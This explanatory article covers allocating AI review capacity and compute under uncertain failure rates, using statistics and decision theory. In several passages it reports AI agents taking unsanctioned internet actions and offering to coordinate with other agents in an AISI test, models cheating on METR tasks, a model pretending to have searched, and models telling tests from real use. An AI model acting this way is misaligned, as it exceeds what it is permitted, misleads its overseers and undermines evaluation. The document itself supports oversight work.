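# Planning AI oversight and compute allocation under uncertain capability and incident parameters

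## What has to be allocated, and why do unknown parameters matter?

Planning AI oversight means deciding how to allocate limited reviewers, tests, audits and computing power to minimise the damage from harmful AI behaviour. The need for it has grown with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as changing code or sending messages with little human supervision. A small share of their actions is harmful because of error, misuse or goals that their developers did not intend. No organisation can check every action, and planners usually have to choose what to check before they know how often the systems fail or how well the checks work. Parameters are numbers like these, which a plan depends on but the planner does not choose.

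### Reviewers and chips

Oversight capacity is the limited staff time, testing, auditing and monitoring compute available to find and stop harmful AI behaviour. A reviewer who spends an hour on one system's logs cannot use that hour to check another system.

Compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems, is scarce in the same way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a laboratory's compute into three uses. Serving customers means running finished models (inference) for the people and businesses that pay to use them. Capability research is the work of making the next models more powerful, through training runs and experiments with new techniques. Safety research makes the models less likely to cause harm. All three use the same chips, so an extra percentage point for safety has to come from customers or capability research.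 For his model, Gan assumes a reference split of 45 percent for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety.

Oversight capacity depends partly on compute. The forecasting group AI Futures Project notes in *How to pace the US frontier* that some safety work uses chips while the agents are running, for instance to improve monitoring. A laboratory that wants more review can therefore hire people or take chips from other work.

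How real laboratories divide their compute is only partly public. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, calculated that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. Anthropic estimates, in a figure cited by Gan, that safety research uses about 6 percent of its research compute, based on best-effort labels from a single week. The company therefore knows its safety share less precisely than its total bill, so a planner who wants to raise that share starts from an uncertain baseline.

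A laboratory's total compute is hard to change at short notice. Laboratories must book much of their capacity years in advance, before they know how much their customers will use, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025. Anthropic can buy extra compute for short periods, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company typically pays more per unit and that its customers already want more than it can supply. In any given month, a laboratory is therefore mostly dividing a fixed amount of compute among competing uses.

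### Who plans, and what each planner controls

Laboratories have the most options. They allocate compute, employ the safety researchers, decide how much testing a model gets and choose when to release it. Deployers, the organisations that put a model to work, control how many actions their agents take, what those agents may access, and how many of their own staff review the results. A deployer can reduce incidents by running fewer agents, but it cannot retrain the model.

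A regulator controls none of this directly and has to work through requirements that somebody can check. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government set minimum compute shares and that auditors with extensive access inside the companies verify them. Its example floors were 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The proposal's weak point is that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, since much work mixes the two. To address this, the proposal would make companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, so that a company doing capability work under that label would pay for it alone and share the benefit with its competitors. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, prefers a conditional rule under which policy should push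 compute and talent out of the risky activities and into customer use or safety work if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold.

Government institutes and private auditors also have to plan, because their staff time is scarce. One US proposal would require developers to submit each frontier model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every release, and its assignment of testers would determine which models were properly examined. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, relies on internal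 teams, independent auditors and board committees but, as Gan observes, does not specify an amount of compute for safety research.

### From actions to incidents

A short formula connects these levers to the harm that planners want to limit:

incident rate = number of actions × failure rate × share that review misses

The failure rate is the share of an AI system's actions that are harmful before any review. The incident rate is the number of harmful actions that get past review per unit of time. If agents take 20,000 actions a month, 0.2 percent of them are harmful, and review misses one harmful action in eight, the incident rate is 20,000 × 0.002 × 0.125, or 5 a month.

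Deployers set the number of actions, safety research can lower the failure rate, and oversight capacity can reduce the share of failures that review misses. Because these factors multiply, an error in any one of them throws the incident forecast off by the same proportion. A planner who puts the failure rate at a quarter of its true value will expect a quarter of the true number of incidents. If the share that review misses is also twice what the planner believed, the true number is eight times the forecast.

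Errors in the forecast matter partly because the best plan depends on the true value, as a small example shows.

### Two fleets and six review teams

A company runs two fleets of AI agents, A and B, each taking 20,000 actions a month. Fleet A has a long record, and its failure rate is 0.2 percent, or 40 harmful actions a month. Fleet B is new, and its failure rate may be 0.05, 0.2 or 0.8 percent, which would mean 10, 40 or 160 harmful actions a month. The company has six review teams, and each team assigned to a fleet halves the number of harmful actions that get past review and become incidents. Fleet A would have 20 incidents a month with one team, 10 with two and 5 with three.

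The halving is a stipulation, but it captures something that holds for most kinds of checking, namely that the first reviewer catches the easy cases and each further one finds less. If *a* teams go to fleet A and the other 6 − *a* go to fleet B, and *B* is the number of harmful actions that fleet B produces, then

incidents per month = 40 × (½)^*a* + *B* × (½)^(6 − *a*)

With seven possible splits and three possible values of *B*, the whole problem fits in a table.

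| Teams on A / teams on B | Incidents if B produces 10 | Incidents if B produces 40 | Incidents if B produces 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/0 | 10.63 | 40.63 | 160.63 |
| 5/1 | 6.25 | 21.25 | 81.25 |
| 4/2 | **5** | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| 3/3 | 6.25 | **10** | 25 |
| 2/4 | 10.63 | 12.5 | **20** |
| 1/5 | 20.31 | 21.25 | 25 |
| 0/6 | 40.16 | 40.63 | 42.5 |

If fleet B produces 10 harmful actions, the best split is four teams on A and two on B, with 5 incidents a month. If it produces 40, the best split is three teams on each, with 10 incidents. If it produces 160, the best split is two teams on A and four on B, with 20 incidents.

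A planner can find these answers without a table by assigning the teams one at a time, each to the fleet where it stops the most harmful actions. This is quicker, and it works for problems far too large to tabulate. On fleet A the first team stops 20 harmful actions, the next 10, then 5, then 2.5. On fleet B, if it produces 160, the first team stops 80, the next 40, then 20, then 10. The six largest numbers are 80, 40, 20 and 10 from fleet B and 20 and 10 from fleet A, so four teams go to B and two to A. Economists call this the principle of equal marginal returns. A planner should keep moving a resource towards the use where the next unit does more good, and stop when the last unit does equal good everywhere, as it does here, where the last team on each fleet stops 10 harmful actions.

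Because each team removes half of the remaining incidents, marginal returns are equal when both fleets have the same number of incidents left, and this is the best split. Setting the two terms of the formula equal gives *a* = 3 − ½ log₂(*B*/40), so the best split moves one team from A to B each time fleet B's harmful actions quadruple.

Planning for the wrong parameter value can more than double the number of incidents. A company that plans for 10 when the true value is 160 has 42.5 incidents a month, when it could have had 20. One that plans for 160 when the true value is 10 has 10.63, when it could have had 5. The proportional increase is the same, but the first mistake adds 22.5 incidents a month and the second about 5.6, so a planner who cares about the number of people harmed has reason to fear the first mistake more.

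### The same principle applied to compute

The principle also applies to a laboratory's compute, although the quantities are harder to pin down. In Gan's model, compute is divided among capability research, safety research and serving customers. When all three receive some compute and no outside limit binds, the best allocation makes the last unit equally valuable in each use. For safety research, that value is the danger still ahead multiplied by the productivity of safety research and by the extra learning from one more unit of compute. Danger is measured as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The productivity of safety research is how much a given amount of it lowers that hazard.

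The hazard ahead corresponds to fleet B's failure rate in the fleet example, and safety productivity corresponds to the halving. Only the failure rate was unknown there, but a laboratory dividing its compute knows neither value and cannot estimate them from repeated trials of a catastrophe. Gan infers safety productivity from the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgements about how much slowing development would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. He describes his results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates.

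### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Not knowing a number can mean several things, and the methods a planner can use depend on which one applies. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where nobody can measure them. Later economists called it ambiguity when the possible outcomes are clear but their probabilities are not.

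If the company had run hundreds of fleets like B, and 50% had produced 10 harmful actions a month, 30% had produced 40 and 20% had produced 160, it would face risk, meaning that it could estimate the probability of each value. Since incidents rise in proportion to harmful actions, it could treat fleet B as though it produced the average, 49. The even split would then give the fewest incidents on average, about 11 a month. If fleet B is the first of its kind, the company knows the three possible values but has no record from which to estimate their probabilities. This is called ambiguity, and planners disagree about how to choose under it.

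Deep uncertainty goes further. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines it as the situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the best model linking actions to consequences or the likelihood of future events. A common wider definition adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. All of these can arise over the two fleets. An outside auditor might give 160 harmful actions in fleet B a probability of 50%, 40 a probability of 30% and 10 a probability of 20%. The auditor's average is 94, which calls for two teams on A and four on B. An engineer might doubt that a fourth team on one fleet would halve anything. A customer might hold that one incident in fleet B, which handles payments, say, is as bad as four in fleet A. If fleet B produces 40 harmful actions, that judgement alone moves a team from A to B,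 as a fourfold rise in the failure rate would. More data would not settle the customer's disagreement with the company, though it might settle the auditor's.

Planners have usually handled such problems by assembling the evidence into a best estimate and then choosing the best plan for that estimate, an approach Lempert and colleagues call predict-then-act. Lempert and colleagues grant that this works when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise it tends to lead either to overconfidence or to gridlock, as the parties argue about the forecast instead of the plan. Lempert (2025) adds in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust in the experts who make them.

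Their clearest case comes from insurance. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks, and wanted to know if the guarantee would save taxpayers money. The answer depended heavily on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners after an attack, which nobody could know. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that it would pay nothing, and that assumption led them to conclude that the guarantee would be costly. Researchers at RAND, the policy research institute where Lempert works, ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 parameters and found that almost any other assumption about those payments reversed the conclusion. This is RAND's account of its own work, so its claim to have influenced the debate deserves some caution.

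Lempert and colleagues propose starting from the plans and asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one to another. Under the formula for the two fleets, four teams on A and two on B is the best split when fleet B produces between 5 and 20 harmful actions a month, an even split is best between 20 and 80, and two on A and four on B is best between 80 and 320. The company therefore only needs to know whether fleet B's failure rate is below 0.1 percent, between 0.1 and 0.4 percent, or above 0.4 percent. This is much easier than finding the exact rate, but still hard when failures are rare and some go unseen.

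## How much can incident records and capability tests tell a planner?

A planner can often tell whether fleet B needs two, three or four review teams by checking a sample of its actions, if the sample resembles normal work and the checkers notice most of the failures in it.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers check *n* actions and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the actions are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

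(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statisticians' rule of three, a system that completes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it takes a million actions a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that if a billion people run agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures.

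By this rule, the company would need 3,000 actions without a failure to show that fleet B's failure rate is below 0.1 percent and that two teams are enough for it. It probably would not get them, because even at a true rate of 0.05 percent, 3,000 actions contain 1.5 failures on average, and the chance of finding none is only 22 percent. In practice the company would have to check more actions and estimate the rate from the failures it found. Checking 10,000 actions, half a month's output, would turn up about 5, 20 or 80 failures at the three possible rates. Twenty failures would put the rate between about 0.12 and 0.31 percent, which is enough to justify an even split. Five would put it between about 0.02 and 0.12 percent, which supports assigning four teams to A and two to B but does not quite rule out the even split.

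The precision of such an estimate depends on how many failures the testers find, not on how many actions they check. Estimating a rate to within 20 percent takes about 100 failures. If one action in 100,000 fails, testers would have to check about ten million actions to find that many.

The rule also assumes that the testers decided in advance when to stop. If they instead restart the count after every failure, without fixing anything, until they get 3,000 clean actions in a row, any system will eventually pass. A system with a failure rate of 0.1 percent, which the test is meant to exclude, would pass after about 19,000 actions on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound that stays valid no matter when the testers stop.

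Li and colleagues bound the chance that the next session fails in a way nobody has seen yet. Developers can often fix or prepare for known failures, so this is the chance that matters for release. The classic Good–Turing estimate of it divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 12 types each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.12 percent. On records of real coding agents, Li and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than a Good–Turing method corrected for repeated checking. Their method still needs test tasks that match deployment or differ from it in a known way, and it counts a trivial new bug the same as a deleted database.

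### What one alarming test showed

Real tests seldom match deployment conditions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm.

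Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent, with an exact 95 percent binomial interval of about 4 to 15 percent. If the true rate were 4 percent, ten or more such runs would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 15 percent, ten or fewer would be about as rare.

This average hides large differences between the models. AISI counted 19 separate actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of the ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in the remaining run.

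| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% (rule of three) |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. The ten runs therefore provide less information than ten unconnected ones would.

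The bigger problem is that the intervals account only for chance variation in which runs went wrong. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within its intended scope. AISI therefore says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Another thousand runs with the same set-up would narrow the intervals but still leave the rate in ordinary use unknown.

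Tests designed to provoke failures can greatly overstate the rate in deployment. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), agents made errors in 41.79 percent of 10,000 turns full of traps. The paper warns against reading this as a failure rate in production. If the company applied that figure to fleet B, it would expect about 8,400 harmful actions a month and send all six review teams there, leaving fleet A's 40 harmful actions unreviewed.

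Tests can also understate the rate if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each kind of standard test as tests, but only 5.4 percent of those from real conversations. This shows that models can tell the difference, but not how much it changes their behaviour.

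### Forecasting failures from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid both distortions by testing each new model on conversations that users had held with an older one. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the new model's release, compared the counts with its behaviour in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI models.

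The forecasts were generally within a factor of five of the rate later measured in real use, and the average error was a factor of 1.75. The worst forecast, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true figure was 35.2.

A forecast can be off by several times and still be good enough for planning, as the two-fleet example shows. If fleet B really produces 40 harmful actions a month, an error of 1.75 times in either direction still leads to the even split, which is the best one. A fivefold error misplaces one team and raises incidents from 10 to 12.5. A 21-fold error misplaces two teams and raises incidents to 21.25.

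Assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one takes much less work than simulation, and for many categories it predicted the new rate about as well. This assumption beat the simulation in 9 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, and the simulation was not significantly better overall. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half. This suggests using last month's rate as the default forecast and saving simulation for new models and new uses.

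The results apply mainly to consumer chat because the forecasts left out business customers and coding agents. The simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size, but the test can still provide evidence of how likely they are. A model that usually refuses a dangerous request might still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such small probabilities to predict what would happen over many more requests than they had tested.

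The researchers measured the probability *p* that each request would produce the harmful output and converted it into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. They could then use a test of 1,000 requests to predict how likely the worst request in 100,000 is to produce the harmful output.

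In one set of experiments, researchers used between 100 and 1,000 requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to predict how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 requests would be. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the remaining errors were large enough to bring the average error to 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. The researchers' method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Their method was much more accurate on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although answering such questions is not the same as taking the action.

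The best split shifts by one team each time fleet B's failure rate quadruples, so a 50-fold error in that rate would misplace nearly three of the company's six teams. Jones and colleagues also tested the method only on new requests of the same kind as the old ones. Real attackers change their requests when the old ones stop working, so errors in deployment could be larger.

Another approach makes the failure more common before measuring it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a small model trained to write more secure code. They reversed the training's effect on the model's next-word probabilities, and continued in the same direction past the original model, until insecure code was common enough to count. They then used the probabilities of the failures they found to estimate how quickly the failure rate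 would fall on the way back to the trained model.

In the paper's opening example, 2,000 samples usually contained no insecure code, whether the model generated them before or after security training, so direct testing at that scale could not show whether the training had helped. ALE needed about 1,000 checked samples for each estimate, where direct counting could need hundreds of thousands, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. However, the evidence comes from one small model and short pieces of code. The method also requires the word probabilities of both versions of the model, so a deployer or regulator could not use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

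Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance sampling, the approach taken in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. This method samples from a more failure-prone version of the model and weights each failure by how likely the real model is to produce it. It worked well when the altered model failed in the same ways as the real one, but otherwise some estimates were too low by a factor of 20 or more.

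### Why incident records undercount

Once fleet B is in use, its incident log provides evidence about real work. The log contains only failures that somebody recognised and reported, and some of the worst are easy to miss. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many consequential failures look like ordinary work, build up over many steps, and weaken the checks that should catch them. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such failures are.

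In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 runs in which teams of AI agents had failed at a task. In 72 percent of them, evidence of the error was available before the failure, but an agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31 percent. At that rate, a company whose log depended on such flags would record fewer than a third of its failures. The figure is rough because an AI model annotated the runs, which came from public test collections rather than a company's daily work.

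Even careful organisations can miss incidents for days, as AISI did during its test. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but nobody noticed it until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Undercounting loosens the bound given by the rule of three. If checkers notice only a share *d* of failures, a record of *n* actions with no observed failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(*n* × *d*). If checkers miss half of all failures and observe none in 10,000 actions, the bound is 600 failures per million actions.

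It also makes trends hard to read, because

reports = number of actions × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose reports about fleet B double from 10 to 20 in a month. Any of the three factors could be responsible.

| | Actions | Failure rate | Share reported | Reports | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 20,000 | 0.2% | 25% | 10 | 40 |
| This month, if use doubled | 40,000 | 0.2% | 25% | 20 | 80 |
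| This month, if failures doubled | 20,000 | 0.4% | 25% | 20 | 80 |
| This month, if detection doubled | 20,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 20 | 40 |

More use or more failures would justify giving fleet B a fourth team, but better detection would be no reason to move reviewers. If the company moved reviewers whenever reports rose, it would often send them to the fleet with the most diligent staff.

The company can count actions in its own logs. To estimate the share of failures that reviewers find, it can plant known failures among the real ones and count how many they catch. It can also have two reviewers check the same actions separately. If one finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second reviewer caught half of what the first one found. If the second reviewer also caught half of all the failures, the true total is about 30, and the two together missed about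 five. This estimate is probably too low, because a failure that is hard for one reviewer to spot is usually hard for the other as well.

### Updating the estimate

Bayesian updating combines new counts with what the planner already believed. The planner gives each possible failure rate a probability, multiplies it by how likely the new counts would be at that rate, and rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

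Suppose the company thinks fleet B probably produces few harmful actions, and its auditor thinks it probably produces many. Reviewers then check 1,000 actions and find 2 failures. They would expect to find 0.5, 2 or 8 at the three possible rates.

| Harmful actions a month | Company before | Company after | Auditor before | Auditor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 31% | 20% | 15% |
| 40 | 30% | 67% | 30% | 80% |
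| 160 | 20% | 2% | 50% | 5% |
| Average | 49 | 33 | 94 | 42 |

Before the check, the company's average supported an even split of the review teams, and the auditor's supported putting four teams on B. Afterwards both averages support an even split, so the company and the auditor can agree on a plan while still disagreeing about the probabilities. This assumes the reviewers found every failure. If they found only half, the averages would be 73 and 105, and the company and the auditor would still disagree about the fourth team.

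The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant as evidence accumulates, although a model update or a new kind of task could change it suddenly. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a Bayesian model for risks that change over time. It predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. When the two differ, it updates its estimates of the risk from the system's data, hardware and models, and it can then restrict whichever part seems responsible.

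CENTRY infers risk from behaviour, starting from ratings that people assign to each component, rather than observing harm directly. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which component is responsible. They offer mathematical guarantees that hold under stated assumptions and an illustrative example, but the contributions they list do not include a comparison of CENTRY's risk estimates with later incidents in a deployed system. Surprise may also be a poor guide to harm, since the failures that Kasneci and Kasneci worry about most look normal.

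### What capability tests add

Capability tests show a planner which tasks an AI system could complete, including harmful ones. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to predict how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

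Time-horizon estimates have become very uncertain for the strongest models. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explained that the upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. The estimate for the later Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. For planning, the Mythos result is better read as a lower limit.

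More tasks, especially harder ones, would narrow these intervals but would not resolve disagreements about what counts as success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave values of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The right scoring method depends on the plan. A company deciding whether to trust the model with long projects has good reason to count cheating as failure. A security team might count at least some of it as success, because a model that finds a forbidden way to reach its goal has shown an ability that matters for oversight.

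Changes to the tasks and the modelling also affect the estimates. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

Critics also doubt that the measure reflects real work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50 percent success rate is little evidence of reliability. This is a good reason to supervise such a model, but it is less reassuring about harmful tasks, since an agent that can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points to records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier and AI can handle only much shorter ones. If he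 is right, a planner who relies on METR's figures will overestimate what agents can do in ordinary work.

The pace of progress is also uncertain, and it determines how soon a test result goes out of date. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, a six-month-old test result is as out of date as a year-old one used to be.

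Here too, part of the disagreement is about what to count. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure was higher, at 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), because METR included models Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from a single jump, the pace had not changed. Outsiders cannot check the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

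### What nobody has measured

With enough checking, a planner can estimate the rate of common failures to within a factor of a few, and can plant failures to measure how many a review team misses. The productivity of safety research is much harder to estimate. ALE did so for one narrow failure by measuring how much security training reduced a particular coding flaw. But a laboratory dividing its compute needs to know how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

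A planner can learn little about the hazard from years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, 36 clean months are compatible with a hazard of up to about 8 percent a month. If a laboratory then doubled its safety research and had another 36 clean months, the bound for the new period would be the same. The record could not show whether the extra research had cut the hazard by nine tenths or done nothing, just as 2,000 clean samples before and after training could not show whether the training had worked. For catastrophes, there is no known safe way to make the failure common enough to count. A planner who disagrees with the judgements behind Gan's figure for safety productivity therefore has no data to settle the disagreement.

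## How should a planner choose when the probabilities are unknown or disputed?

A laboratory with no data on the hazard still has to divide its compute, and a company that has not yet tested fleet B still has to assign its six review teams. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for these decisions. Some rules need a probability for every scenario, while others need only a list of scenarios or a limit on acceptable harm. They do not all give the same split of teams between the two fleets.

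They do agree that a planner should discard any plan that another dominates, meaning the other does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes this principle as close to universally accepted. Applying it removes four of the seven splits. For instance, at all three failure rates, giving fleet B five teams leads to more incidents than giving it four. The table shows the other three splits, with regret in brackets. Regret is how many more incidents a split allows than the best split for that scenario.

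| Teams on A / teams on B | B produces 10 | B produces 40 | B produces 160 | Most incidents | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/2 | 5 (0) | 12.5 (2.5) | 42.5 (22.5) | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| 3/3 | 6.25 (1.25) | 10 (0) | 25 (5) | 25 | **5** |
| 2/4 | 10.63 (5.63) | 12.5 (2.5) | 20 (0) | **20** | 5.63 |

Manski writes that there is no clearly best way to choose among plans like these. In the formulas below, *L*(*c*, *s*) is the loss from plan *c* in scenario *s*, measured in incidents per month.

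### Averaging over a prior

A planner can give each scenario a probability *p*(*s*), called a prior, and pick the plan with the lowest average loss:

minimise over *c*: Σ *p*(*s*) × *L*(*c*, *s*)

Suppose the company is fairly sure that fleet B is safe, and gives the three scenarios probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent. Assigning four teams to A and two to B then results in an average of 6.35 incidents a month (0.90 × 5 + 0.08 × 12.5 + 0.02 × 42.5). The average is 6.93 for an even split and 10.96 for two teams on A and four on B, so the company sends four teams to A.

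This rule is attractive because it uses everything the planner believes, including weak beliefs. It weights a terrible outcome by its probability, so a far-fetched scenario cannot dominate the plan unless its harm is enormous. The philosopher John Broome concedes that the evidence on climate change does not determine the probabilities, but he still advises policymakers to keep expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values".

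Which plan is best may depend on a guess. If the company raised the probability of 160 from 2 to 6 percent, and lowered the probability of 10 to match, the even split would come out ahead. Nobody could tell 2 percent from 6 percent for a fleet with no record. And if fleet B does produce 160, the company's choice leads to 22.5 extra incidents a month. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) take the main worry behind the search for other rules to be that a plan that is best on one guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence also allows.

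In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises the habit of reporting exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". He blames incentives, because the scientific community and the public both reward strong, simple conclusions. One variety is "dueling certitudes", in which different assumptions lead to contradictory predictions. The company's average of 49 harmful actions and the auditor's 94 would be an example if each side presented its figure as a finding.

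Bayesians can reply that a written prior at least makes the guess visible. The auditor can see the 2 percent and object to it, and new counts will correct it. Giving every scenario the same probability is also a guess, because the result depends on how the scenarios are divided. Equal weights on 10, 40 and 160 give an average of 70, which supports the even split. If someone divides the third scenario into 160 from error and 160 from misuse, and weights all four equally, the average rises to 92.5. Fleet B then gets a fourth team without any new information about the fleet.

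### Guarding against the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed much of decision theory in the 1930s and 1940s, wanted a way to act without a prior. According to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), which grants that a credible prior may make the Bayesian approach compelling, he argued for rules that give satisfactory results whatever the truth turns out to be. The rule most closely linked to his name looks only at each plan's worst scenario:

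minimise over *c*: the largest *L*(*c*, *s*) over all scenarios *s*

On the two fleets, the worst-case rule assigns two teams to A and four to B, because that split never leads to more than 20 incidents a month. This guarantee is the rule's main advantage, and it matters most where an organisation could not survive a bad outcome. The rule also suits planning against a real opponent, since people who want to misuse fleet B will look for its weakest point and try to bring about the worst case. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studies such rules as ways of playing against nature, but no opponent sets fleet B's error rate to harm the company.

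In exchange for the guarantee, the company accepts that if fleet B produces only 10 harmful actions, it will have 10.63 incidents a month when it could have had 5. It makes this trade whether the chance of 160 harmful actions is one in two or one in a million, because the rule does not take likelihood into account.

The choice therefore depends on which scenarios the planner includes. If the planner adds the possibility that fleet B produces 640 harmful actions, fleet B gets a fifth team under the rule. If the planner adds the possibility that every one of fleet B's actions might be harmful, all six teams go to B and nobody reviews fleet A. Limiting the list to plausible scenarios is sensible, but it requires the planner to make a rough judgement of probability about the extreme cases, where evidence is thinnest.

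The worst-case rule can also make evidence useless. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that the rule typically leads to "no-data rules", which keep the existing policy regardless of a study's results. The fleet example has a similar problem. Suppose the company plans to check a random sample of fleet B's actions and use the result to decide the split. If fleet B really produces 160 harmful actions, any policy that sometimes sends it more or fewer than four teams will average more than 20 incidents, while always sending four teams never averages more than 20. Under the worst-case rule, the company should therefore send four teams and disregard the sample.

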